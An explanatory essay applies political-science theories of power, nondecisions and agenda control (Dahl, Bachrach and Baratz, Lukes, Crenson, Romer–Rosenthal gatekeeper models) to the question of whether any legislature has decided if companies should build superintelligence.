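# Nondecisions and agenda control over whether to build advanced AI

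## Three views of power, and the question whether to build advanced AI

Agenda control is the ability to determine which questions and options a deciding body considers. Political scientists have debated it as a form of power since the early 1960s, when Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that a group can get its way without winning any argument if the arguments that would threaten it never start. Their term "nondecision" roughly means blocking a challenge before it reaches anyone who could decide it. The idea bears on artificial intelligence because companies are trying to build systems that would surpass people in most or all fields, and people dispute whether any legislature or electorate has had a chance to decide if companies should build them.

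### Counting winners in New Haven

In the 1950s American scholars disagreed about who ran American cities. Sociologists such as Floyd Hunter, who studied Atlanta, kept finding that a small elite did, while political scientists found that influence was spread over many groups. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, studied New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He started from the idea that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. To measure power, he chose three areas of public business: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for office. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, describes how he used interviews and public records to identify everyone who took part in decisions in those areas between 1955 and 1959.

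For each decision, Dahl noted who had proposed the option that won, who had vetoed somebody else's proposal, and who had proposed something that lost. He counted these as individual "successes" and "defeats", as Steven Lukes recounts in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, enlarged in 2005), and judged the people with the largest share of successes to be the most influential. Different people were most influential in each area. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, calls this the "pluralist" conclusion that no single group ran the city. G. William Domhoff, in *Who Rules America?*, later disputed almost every key finding about New Haven, but the dispute over Dahl's method lasted longer.

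The method needs an open dispute, so it can't measure power where nobody disagrees in public. Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's approach, reasoned that direct conflict comes closest to an experiment, because two sides want incompatible things and an observer can see which of them gets its way. Dahl likewise required anyone who believed in a ruling class to identify key decisions on which the supposed elite wanted one thing and other groups another, and to show that the elite regularly prevailed. This demand is fair in one respect, because it allows a claim about power to be proved wrong.

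### Disputes that never open

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, found their best example in Dahl's book. Mayor Richard Lee had set up a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to accompany his redevelopment programme. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had virtually no power. Yet he also remarked that Lee was skilful at estimating what the commission would support or reject. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing its members would think worth opposing. The absence of proposals and vetoes from the commission fits both accounts. To choose between them, a researcher would have to know what Lee would have proposed if he had not been trying to anticipate the commission's reaction.

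From cases like this they concluded that power has a second "face". People exercise it when they sustain the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public life. A year later Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described the practice as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. They still required some conflict, meaning that someone must have a grievance, even if it never becomes a political issue. Where everybody seems content, they thought an observer had no empirical way to tell a genuine consensus from an enforced one.

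Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete. If power can keep a complaint out of a council chamber, it may also keep people from forming the complaint, by shaping what they notice, believe and want. He argued that people might accept their place in an existing order because they can imagine no alternative, see it as natural and unchangeable, or value it as beneficial. Treating the absence of grievances as genuine consent therefore rules out manipulated consent by definition. Lukes also objected that Bachrach and Baratz still focused too much on individual decisions. An institution's ordinary routines can keep an issue out of politics without anyone choosing that result.

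This wider view is harder to support with evidence. Polsby had already complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Lukes answered that claims about real interests (what people would choose if they were free of the power exercised over them) must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute.

| Dimension of power | What it looks at | Conflict it requires | Evidence it accepts |
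|---|---|---|---|
| First: prevailing in an open dispute | Decisions on key issues | Open conflict between stated policy preferences | Records and interviews showing whose proposals won, lost or met a veto |
| Second: keeping a dispute from decision | Decisions and nondecisions, actual and potential issues | Observable conflict, open or covert | Grievances that never became public issues, and the acts or rules that stopped them |
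| Third: shaping wants so that no dispute arises | Control of the agenda, with or without anyone's decision, and the formation of preferences | Latent conflict is enough | Testable hypotheses about what people would want without that influence |

Baldwin argues that Dahl was not naive, though the table makes him look so beside Lukes. Dahl's initial, broad definition of power covers all three rows, and *Who Governs?* itself contains instances of agenda control and of leaders who shape preferences. In Baldwin's view, Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of the book's six measures of influence as if it were the only one. This defence of Dahl seems right, and it also suggests reading the table modestly, as three places to look for power, each with its own standard of proof.

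Daniel Little (2010), in *Lukes on power*, argues that Lukes says little about mechanisms, the social arrangements that let one group control an agenda or shape another group's wants. Anyone who applies Lukes's scheme to a new case has to supply them. Lukes conceded in the second edition that it had been a mistake to define power as acting against the interests of others, since teachers and parents have power too. Showing that someone controls an agenda is therefore not enough to show that they are causing harm.

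### What the companies are trying to build

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across most or all fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superior only at chess. American documents from the autumn of 2026 onward may use the term more broadly, because on 29 September President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Free Press Journal, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the industry usually reserves the word for AI that surpasses human capability, so the change extends it to present-day systems. The question whether to build concerns the older meaning, because present-day systems are already in use.

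Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, used the word in that older sense when he wrote in autumn 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from Common Dreams, reports that he expected coming models to be capable of automating AI research and improving themselves. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, told TVW in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field as a whole is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans, and that nobody knows how to do this safely. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have all signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", but given the term's new official meaning, their signatures do not show that each of them is pursuing superintelligence in the older sense.

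Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, believe performance will keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. If it does, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, which is less than one term of a United States senator. He adds that this is not a given and that other researchers are more sceptical. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has warned that Congress has perhaps a year left to act, and he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. Even with that disagreement unsettled, legislators who think the companies might succeed already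 face the question whether to build advanced AI.

### Four questions

People often raise four questions about superintelligence together: whether to build it, how fast, under what rules, and for whose benefit. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, responding to Wang, called on Congress to rein in the frontier labs, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Reining in the labs concerns rules, a pause concerns speed, and only the ban answers whether to build it. A pause with no end date comes close to a ban, but a person can consistently support such a pause and still want superintelligence later.

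Who benefits is also a separate question. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing of the accord, with China in mind as the loser. LeCun fears capture and centralized control of AI more than he fears the machines. Both men have a view about who should end up in control, but someone could hold either view without having asked whether anyone should build superintelligence.

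A statement about the rules for advanced AI can assume that it will be built. The signatories of the 29 September accord declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted by IANS in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). This makes each company responsible and sets safety as the standard, but it assumes that the companies will develop the technology. Denying the sentence leaves that assumption in place, because a company that is not responsible for developing its technology safely is still a company that develops it.

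The detailed commitments give little support to a stricter reading, on which a company that cannot develop its technology safely would have to stop. Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, lists them as internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. None of the four provides for a decision about whether to build. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

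People can take an activity for granted without suppressing opposition to it. Officials who write licensing rules for brewers take brewing for granted, but they need not have silenced any prohibitionists. The American government has also at times stated its position on advanced AI openly. An executive order of June 2026 makes it United States policy to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities" (Federal Register, 2026). Anyone can read that and oppose it, though it concerns advanced AI in general, and the passage that sets out the policy does not mention superintelligence.

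### What AI does to power, and who has power over AI

Scholars have already applied the three dimensions of power to AI, but to how AI systems shape decisions rather than to whether to build them. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, a paper from Columbia University, Zachary Tumin and Rasmus Edelmann (2025) propose a fourth face of power, in which AI systems forecast what is likely to happen, rank the possible futures, prepare a response and sometimes trigger it before anyone has consciously decided anything. The people who design these systems therefore shape decisions in advance. For instance, a hospital's predictive model sorts patients by risk, so some already appear urgent by the time a doctor looks at the screen.

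Swati Srivastava and Justin Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, sort the uses of AI by three kinds of power derived from Lukes's scheme and by the domains of violence, markets and rights. A government can use autonomous weapons directly against an enemy. It can also use surveillance to strengthen its position over its own population, or tailor propaganda to the weaknesses of individual citizens. Companies gain too, for example by owning computing resources that others need. Srivastava and Bullock then ask how this affects states' claims to sovereignty over the digital world.

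Both papers are about what governments and companies can do to other people once they have AI. The charge of agenda control is about a different subject, which is who has power over whether anyone builds AI in the first place. Tumin and Edelmann write that leaders must decide which systems to build, but they mean systems for finance, health, logistics and the like. A society could make all those choices well without ever having considered whether it wanted superintelligence.

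The two subjects do overlap in the AI companies. Segal reports that the United States government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the country exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The labs also understand their models better than regulators do. A legislature that never takes up the question in effect lets the companies answer it, because they have the money and expertise to keep building. Their resources may also help them protect that freedom, though this is not evidence that they have used them that way.

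### The charge

One part of the charge is that companies, officials or the ordinary workings of political institutions have kept the question of whether to build advanced AI from being decided. This is a claim about the second dimension of power, and it can be true even if people ask the question publicly. Andrea Miotti asked it in *Time* magazine on 23 September, six days before the accord, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), and Ansari asks it as a member of Congress. If the charge is true, something keeps demands like theirs from reaching a body that would have to accept or reject them.

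The other part, which concerns the third dimension, is that the people who promote advanced AI have led the public to see no alternative to it. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of spreading a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Wang has come close to conceding that the industry thinks this way. In the same post where he announced that superintelligence was arriving, he urged his colleagues to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely.

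Either part could be true without the other. A legislature might never schedule a vote even though most voters object, and the public might resign itself to superintelligence even though its representatives regularly debate a ban. To show that a decision was blocked, a researcher needs evidence of a demand and of the obstacle that stopped it. A belief that there is no alternative is harder to trace to anyone's power, since people may have looked at the competition between companies and countries and judged it correctly.

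## What a nondecision is and how one can be shown

Whether someone has kept a question from being decided depends on what counts as a nondecision. Bachrach and Baratz gave three different accounts of the term between 1962 and 1970, and their critics replied that none of the three gave researchers anything definite to look for.

### From 1962 to 1970

*Two Faces of Power*, by Bachrach and Baratz, describes people who sustain the rules and values that keep issues out of public life. These people sometimes act openly. For example, senators can publicly keep a bill from a vote by defeating a motion for cloture, the procedure by which the United States Senate ends a debate so that it can vote. But Bachrach and Baratz thought that keeping issues out succeeded best when it left no trace in decisions on specific issues.

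A year later Bachrach and Baratz defined a "nondecision-making situation" as one in which dominant values, accepted rules, power relations among groups and the instruments of force, alone or in combination, prevent grievances from developing into issues that call for a decision. On this definition, nobody in particular has to do the preventing. The "mobilization of bias" can be enough, meaning the values, rules and procedures of a political system that regularly favour some groups and issues over others. They took the phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whose summary Lukes quotes: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

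The 1963 paper distinguishes a nondecision from a decision not to act. A committee that debates a pesticide ban and votes it down has decided not to act. If it votes to postpone the question indefinitely, it has decided not to decide. Either way, the minutes record a date and the names of the people who voted. In a nondecision, the complaint about the pesticide never becomes a question for the committee, so there is nothing to reject or postpone. Similarly, if Congress debated a ban on superintelligence and defeated it, the result would not be a nondecision, even if AI companies had paid for most of the lobbying, because the ban's opponents would have won an open dispute.

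The third account appeared in *Power and Poverty* (1970), which reports Bachrach and Baratz's research in Baltimore. It defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a latent or manifest challenge to the values or interests of whoever makes it. According to the book, such a decision can stop a demand before anyone voices it, while it is still covert, before it reaches the body that could decide it, or, failing all that, when officials carry out the policy that grants it. Tenants who want a limit on rents, for example, may say nothing because they fear eviction, or may complain only to each other. They may go to the city council and find that no member will introduce their proposal. Or the council may adopt the limit and then appoint no inspectors to enforce it. A researcher who counted winners and losers would record that last case as a success for the tenants.

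Lukes explains the change of definition as a reply to critics, who had said that when B keeps quiet because he anticipates A's reaction, nothing verifiable has happened. If a nondecision is a decision, somebody made it and a researcher can look for it. But Bachrach and Baratz also allowed that such decisions may not be overt, may not concern any particular issue, and may not be conscious attempts to exclude anybody. They wrote that merely supporting the established political process tends to have the same effect. The new definition then loses most of its advantage, because almost everyone in public office supports that process.

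The definitions also treat one common case differently. The chair of a legislative committee refuses to schedule a bill, and the bill dies. By the standard of 1963 this looks like deciding not to decide. By the standard of 1970 it is a nondecision, and *Power and Poverty* gives the Rules Committee of the House of Representatives as an example. For the question whether to build advanced AI, the later standard is more useful. The chair has made a decision, but the legislature has not, and the charge is that legislatures and other public authorities never get to make one. (Formal models of gatekeeping analyse how much power such a chair has.)

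### Silence in Springdale

Bachrach and Baratz took their example of an unvoiced demand from *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958), Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a rural American community they called Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals, and that by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. They had also realised that the leaders could use authority, power and influence against them, and often did. Bachrach and Baratz admit that the administrators' silence was a decision, but point out that nobody else had decided anything about the complaints.

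This is a case of anticipated reactions, which means holding back a demand because one expects others to refuse or punish it. People can misjudge what others will do, which the 1963 paper calls the "rule of misanticipated reactions". Someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, then finds out that he misread that person or that no punishment was ever coming. If the administrators had misread Springdale's leaders in this way, their silence would tell us little about the leaders' power. A researcher therefore has to show both that people held back and that they had good reason to.

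Raymond Wolfinger, a political scientist at Berkeley, drew a different lesson from the same town in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). He noted that Springdale also had a Community Club, through which residents pressed the village board to act. When a measure's supporters had gathered enough backing, the board gave way because its members feared that the club would otherwise run candidates against them. In this case, the officials were the ones anticipating a reaction. Wolfinger cites a similar case from Seattle, where Delbert Miller had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a right-to-work law, which would have stopped employers and unions from making union membership a condition of employment, but they were afraid to support it in public, and it was defeated.

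Wolfinger's examples do not explain away the administrators' silence, because a club that helps popular causes is of little use to people whose cause is unpopular. But the examples show that silence alone is poor evidence of who holds power. A member of Congress who privately wants to ban superintelligence might say nothing for fear of ridicule, and an AI company that privately wants no regulation might also stay silent for fear of the voters.

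### Gary and East Chicago

Wolfinger complained that nobody, Bachrach and Baratz included, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. In the same year, Matthew Crenson published *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, in which he asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. As Lukes recounts, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully account for the differences between cities. He then looked closely at Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

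The comparison gave Crenson some indication of what would have happened otherwise, which Bachrach and Baratz had lacked in New Haven. If people in Gary had been content with the smoke because steelworkers generally were, people in East Chicago should have been too. The two cities differed in other ways. U.S. Steel had built Gary, dominated it and was responsible for its prosperity, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party.

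Crenson argued that U.S. Steel held up the issue of air pollution in Gary largely by doing nothing. For a long time nobody raised it, because people anticipated how the company would react. Then activists raised it, and for some years they got nowhere. One of them recalled that company executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible, and never do anything one way or the other. He wished there had been a fight, because a fight might have accomplished something. The issue finally reached the city's agenda mainly because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, the company influenced the content of the ordinance while taking hardly any part in drafting it. Counting successes and defeats, as Dahl did, would have turned up almost none for U.S. Steel.

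Two cities are a small sample, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a thriving issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties usually made this less likely too, because clean air offers few of the specific favours that party machines like to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to thrive. Crenson's explanation was that the party would try to bargain for industry's influence.

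Gary and East Chicago differed in both their industry and their parties, so comparing them alone can't show which difference caused the delay. The result from the wider sample helps, because the pollution issue fared better where a powerful company and a strong party were both present, as in Gary, than where there was only a powerful company. This makes U.S. Steel's reputation a more likely cause of the delay than the party.

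The study does not rule out other explanations. Crenson himself stressed that clean air is a collective good. Everybody gains a little from it, while a few firms bear the cost, so opposition is concentrated and support is thin. Wolfinger, citing the economist Mancur Olson, notes that a person may sensibly stay out of collective action because one more participant is unlikely to change the result. A city could put up with bad air for that reason, even if nobody's reputation discouraged action. Crenson also found that political leaders tended to neglect dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern, which suggests that one issue can displace another without anybody planning it.

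Lukes regarded Crenson's book as an advance. He thinks anyone who claims that power was exercised must give reasons to believe that people would otherwise have acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that stopped them. In his view Crenson did both, since people would rather not be poisoned and U.S. Steel's inaction kept them from acting on that preference. But Lukes adds the condition that pollution control would not have meant unemployment, which is a lot to assume in a city that depended on one steel company. Some residents may have chosen their wages over their health, in which case the city's silence was partly their own choice.

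Geoffrey Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that by turning 51 cities into "little more than statistical artifacts", Crenson had lost sight of the communities whose power relations he was meant to study. This seems to be a complaint about the kind of book Crenson wrote, and it doesn't dispute his findings. Debnam also objected that the theory needs an exact boundary between political and non-political matters, since a nondecision operates only at that boundary, and that nobody can draw one. That is true for many subjects, but a pollution ordinance either exists or doesn't, and Crenson could date both of the ordinances he studied.

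Debnam's more damaging point is that although it is legitimate to ask why a city failed to do something, this becomes a question about power only if the inaction was intentional. Crenson has good evidence that people in Gary deferred to U.S. Steel. His evidence that U.S. Steel meant them to is weaker, though the executives' evasiveness suggests they knew their silence helped the company. Lukes does not require intention. In his example, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug without checking its effects exercises power over its customers even if it didn't know of the danger, because it could have found out. Cigarette makers, by contrast, did not exercise this power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. Lukes's standard seems better for institutions, which can do a great deal that no single member intends.

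### The wider objections

Critics also attacked the idea of a nondecision itself, partly on the grounds that nobody can observe something that doesn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated this in 1963. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible to the naked eye, but said that a researcher can observe both the latent issue (a conflict or grievance that has not become a matter for public decision) and the mobilization of bias, and so can study how the bias affects the issue. To the charge that this meant reading minds, they replied that courts routinely infer intentions from behaviour. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to Debnam, they accused him of contradicting himself by claiming both that ordinary analysis of decisions could detect nondecisions and that nondecisions were non-events, which no one could detect.

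Bachrach and Baratz were right that agenda rules and complaints can be observed. A rule is written down somewhere, and a complaint usually leaves some trace with the people who made it. But a researcher can observe a biased rule and a complaint without learning whether the rule stopped the complaint. Their fieldwork didn't help their case either. According to Wolfinger, *Power and Poverty* advises that questioning the people concerned will be of little use, because they may be unaware of nondecisions, want to conceal them, or be preoccupied with their defeats. He adds that Bachrach and Baratz surveyed residents of Baltimore and then hardly mentioned the results.

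A worse problem is that an infinite number of things do not happen. Polsby, whom Lukes quotes on this, asked which of them a researcher should count as significant, and distrusted any list that outsiders drew up without regard to what residents wanted. Wolfinger thought there were so many possible nondecisions that people of any ideology could find ones they liked. His best evidence came from *Power and Poverty*, in which Bachrach and Baratz counted it as a nondecision when conservatives received seats on Baltimore's boards and commissions, and also when liberals held majorities on its task forces. They also counted the main business association's support for racial integration, because they thought it deepened the split between "bourgeois" and militant Black residents. If appointing either conservatives or liberals confirms a theory, it is hard to think of an appointment that would refute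 it. Wolfinger also pointed out that the 1970 definition seems to make every victory by a decision-maker a nondecision.

Bachrach and Baratz answered Polsby's problem of infinite absences by requiring a grievance, which rules out most of them. Lukes thought this ruled out too much, since power can also keep people from having complaints. By 1975, Bachrach and Baratz suspected that their idea of interests had been too narrow.

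The requirement still doesn't settle what caused the silence. Wolfinger observed that if a theory predicts that people with a certain grievance will demand action, and they don't, the researcher can't tell whether someone exercised power or the theory was wrong. This was too pessimistic. He mentions Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing places might identify non-events in one of them, and Crenson used that method. Wolfinger also produced evidence against a claimed nondecision, the suggestion that Mayor Lee had deferred to New Haven's Citizens Action Commission. He replied that by the early 1960s the commission was reputed to be under the mayor's control, and that in 1966 New Haven scored $790.25 per resident on a measure of the size of urban renewal programmes, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. Lee could still have shaped the details to suit the commission, but he can't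 have been very timid.

In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger also conceded that analysts who look only at overt conflict miss many exercises of power, and said he knew of no researcher who had disputed this. Dahl, after all, had counted proposals that passed without opposition. But Wolfinger rejected the notion of a nondecision as superfluous, because scholars were already studying its parts, such as the effects of different forms of government on policy, without using the word. He may be right that the word is unnecessary, but a researcher who drops it still has to explain why some questions never reach a vote.

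Debnam's central criticism was that Bachrach and Baratz conflated covert control with the mobilization of bias. In covert control, someone arranges behind the scenes for a demand to fail. The mobilization of bias may work against a demand without anyone directing it. Debnam added that it may even work against the people in charge, which the 1970 definition rules out. Bachrach and Baratz responded by restating their theory. According to *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, power in a reasonably stable political system belongs mainly to those who shape or reinforce the prevailing norms, myths, institutions and procedures, and only secondarily to those who make decisions or set agendas.

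That reply calls the restated claim the major assumption on which the concept rests, so the claim can't also serve as evidence, and the reply doesn't answer Debnam's criticism. A researcher who wants to say who is responsible for an absence needs the distinction. Suppose a legislature has never discussed superintelligence. An observer in the public gallery couldn't tell which of three explanations was right. A party leader may have quietly told committee chairs to leave the subject alone, which would be covert control. The committees may have been set up to deal with existing industries, and so have no place for a proposal that an industry should not exist, which would be bias. Or the members may have been busy with the budget.

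### Four tests for advanced AI

These arguments suggest what a researcher would have to show before concluding that the question whether to build superintelligence has undergone a nondecision.

1. Some people have a grievance, or an interest, at stake in the answer.
2. Bodies with the authority to decide the question do not take it up.
3. Identifiable acts, rules or expectations keep it out, to someone's benefit.
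4. Without those obstacles, such a body would probably have taken it up.

Bachrach and Baratz require a grievance, which answers Polsby's worry that outsiders will choose non-events to suit themselves. That requirement is easy to meet here, since Congresswoman Ansari and Andrea Miotti have both publicly demanded a prohibition. Unvoiced interests also count under the test, because people may have a stake in a technology they have never heard of. But they need better evidence than an open demand does, because the researcher is judging other people's interests for them.

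To take the question up, a body must consider whether anyone should build superintelligence, and it must be able to answer no. A hearing on how to make advanced AI safe does not qualify if nobody there may propose stopping. A bill to ban superintelligence that the full legislature debated and rejected would qualify, and the charge of nondecision would then fail for that legislature. The body also needs the authority to act on its answer. A town council can pass a resolution against superintelligence, but it has little power over a data centre in another state.

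The test about obstacles is the most useful one for distinguishing a nondecision from neglect. To meet it, a researcher should be able to name the rule that excludes the question, the person who withheld it from the agenda, or the reaction that people feared. If the obstacle is a fear, the researcher should also check whether it was well founded, as the school administrators' fear was in Springdale. Almost any question's absence from the agenda benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary is not enough to show an obstacle. The beneficiaries also need not be an elite. *Power and Poverty* remarks that the mobilization of bias often favours a clear majority, as opponents of the Vietnam War had learned. If most Americans wanted superintelligence and the rules of Congress kept a minority from contesting it, that could still be a nondecision.

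Most claims that a nondecision occurred will probably fail for lack of evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Crenson had such evidence because he could compare Gary with East Chicago, a neighbouring city that was much like it except in its industry and politics. Superintelligence offers no comparison that close. A researcher could compare countries, but governments watch one another, and one may keep quiet about a ban because it expects its rivals to build anyway. It might work better to compare how the same legislature treated another dangerous technology, or how it behaved before and after a particular obstacle disappeared. These comparisons will be rougher than Crenson's and can show at most that a nondecision probably occurred.

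Lukes identified a further complication when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose that lobbying and fear of falling behind China were both present, and that either alone would have kept a ban off Congress's agenda. Congress would not have considered one even without the lobbying. Lukes would still say that the lobbyists exercised power in what he calls the "operative" sense, but not in the "effective" sense, because they did not change the result. The fourth test requires an obstacle that made a difference, so the lobbying would fail it. That seems right for a claim about why the question is missing, but the lobbyists may still have tried to keep it out.

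### When the issue surfaces

Bachrach and Baratz ended their 1963 paper with a prediction about what happens when someone pushes a latent issue into public view. Their example was the demands of Black Americans in the South, which had recently emerged. They expected that defenders of existing arrangements would then probably use the mobilization of bias, including customs and procedures that had worked unnoticed, "directly and consciously" against the people demanding redress. The dispute would move into the ordinary process of decision. They thought that using the bias openly would also endanger it, presumably because people can challenge a rule more easily once they have seen someone use it against them.

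Gary does not fit the prediction well. U.S. Steel did not act openly even after air pollution had become a public issue there, yet it still influenced the ordinance. Its reputation may have made open action unnecessary. AI companies and their allies in government could not rely on reputation in the same way if they lacked one like U.S. Steel's, or if their opponents did not fear it. The demand to ban superintelligence is already public, so if Bachrach and Baratz were right, anyone determined to keep that demand from reaching a decision should by now be deliberately using rules and procedures against it, and researchers should be able to find records of this.

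## How control of the options changes the outcome

A committee chair who refuses to schedule a bill has some power, and since the late 1970s economists and political scientists have used simple voting models to study how much. In these models, a person who controls the options can move the result far from what the majority wants without bribing or persuading anyone. How far depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody decides anything.

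### Accept or refuse

Most of the models start from the median voter, whose ideal is in the middle of everyone's. Suppose people disagree about one quantity, such as the size of a school budget, and each prefers amounts nearer to their own ideal. In a majority vote, the median voter's ideal defeats any larger amount, because the median voter and everyone who wants less vote against the larger amount. Likewise, it defeats any smaller amount. If anyone may propose an amount, the median voter's ideal should win.

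In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) pointed out that often only one body may make proposals. At the time, 22 American states required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. Officials would draw up a budget, and residents could only accept or refuse it. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever makes such a proposal the "agenda setter", and they assume it wants to spend as much as possible, like a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schooling. If the voters refuse, spending goes to a default that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the default. The worse the default is for voters, the more effectively the setter can use it as a threat to get a larger budget approved.

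Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will pay rather than keep it, and if it is bad enough they will approve a sum that every one of them considers too large. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same logic to Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base that reflected the district's spending in 1916. They expected districts with a low base to spend more in the 1970s than similar districts with a high one, because voters in low-base districts faced a worse default if they rejected the proposed budget. They were still developing a test of this when they published.

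### Refusing to open the question

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay (1983) analysed a gatekeeper, who can keep a subject from the legislature but cannot control what the legislature does with it once it arrives. Shepsle and Weingast (1987) explain in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that a committee that sends a bill to the legislature may get "rolled", meaning that other members amend the bill until the committee would rather have had no bill at all. A committee that foresees this withholds the bill. Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar of Congress, called its committees "dim dungeons of silence" in 1885 because bills sent to them often never came back.

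Shepsle and Weingast stress that a gatekeeper can only block change. A gatekeeper can protect the default but cannot improve on it without taking a risk, while a setter needs the voters' approval to change anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature can choose any policy from 0, which allows no development of superintelligence, to 100, which sets no limits. The median voter wants 30, meaning some development within tight limits. Another member, the proposer, wants 80. The default is 90.

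If the proposer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the legislature adopts 80. The median voter's ideal is 30, so she accepts 80, which is 50 points away, because the default of 90 is 60 points away. If members can amend the proposal freely, a member will propose 30, and a majority prefers it to both 80 and 90.

Now suppose the member who wants 80 is a gatekeeper and expects free amendment. He keeps the question closed because opening it would lead to 30, which is 50 points from his ideal, while keeping it closed leaves 90, which is only 10 points away.

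With a default of 0, the proposer does worse because the median voter now accepts nothing above 60, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The gatekeeper now opens the question himself, because he prefers 30 to 0.

| Who controls the agenda | Outcome if the default is 90 | Outcome if the default is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; members amend freely | 30 | 30 |
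| A proposer who wants 80 and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 80 | 60 |
| A gatekeeper who wants 80 and expects free amendment | 90 | 30 |

The gatekeeper who leaves the policy at 90 would prefer somewhat stricter limits, and could truthfully say so in public. A committee chair's speeches in favour of regulating AI are therefore weak evidence that he would let the legislature vote on it. Because no vote is held, the voting record doesn't show that a majority would have voted for 30. Blocking the vote in this way is a nondecision by Bachrach and Baratz's later definition, and a chair who can guess how his colleagues would vote can do it without a conspiracy.

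The gatekeeper might behave differently if he could also kill the bill after his colleagues had amended it. He would accept anything between 70 and 90, and the median voter, knowing this, would settle for about 70. That would be much better than 90 for her and no worse for him, since 70 and 90 are equally far from his ideal. Shepsle and Weingast thought that committees in Congress had this kind of veto because their members dominated the conferences that reconcile the House and Senate versions of a bill. They also used the veto to explain why House members rarely signed discharge petitions, which take a bill away from a committee if 218 members sign, and why the bill almost never became law even when a petition succeeded. There was little point in forcing a bill out of committee if the committee could still stop it later.

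### Who needs a decision

Where AI development is lawful unless the legislature forbids it, inaction favours building. People who want limits must get a bill past every gatekeeper, any one of whom can block it. American companies are broadly in this position, since they need no licence to train a more capable model, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 did not change that.

New medicines have the opposite default. In the United States, a manufacturer may not sell one until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so if the agency does nothing, the medicine stays off the market. Under a 1938 act, a manufacturer could go ahead if the agency raised no objection within a set period, but Congress changed the law in 1962 to require approval. After that change, the same officials could keep the same drug off the market by doing nothing, when doing nothing would previously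 have allowed its sale.

The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect, because approval of a medicine mainly controls its sale. Many people who fear superintelligence think it would be dangerous as soon as it existed, whether or not anyone sold it. For them, approval would have to come before a company trained the system.

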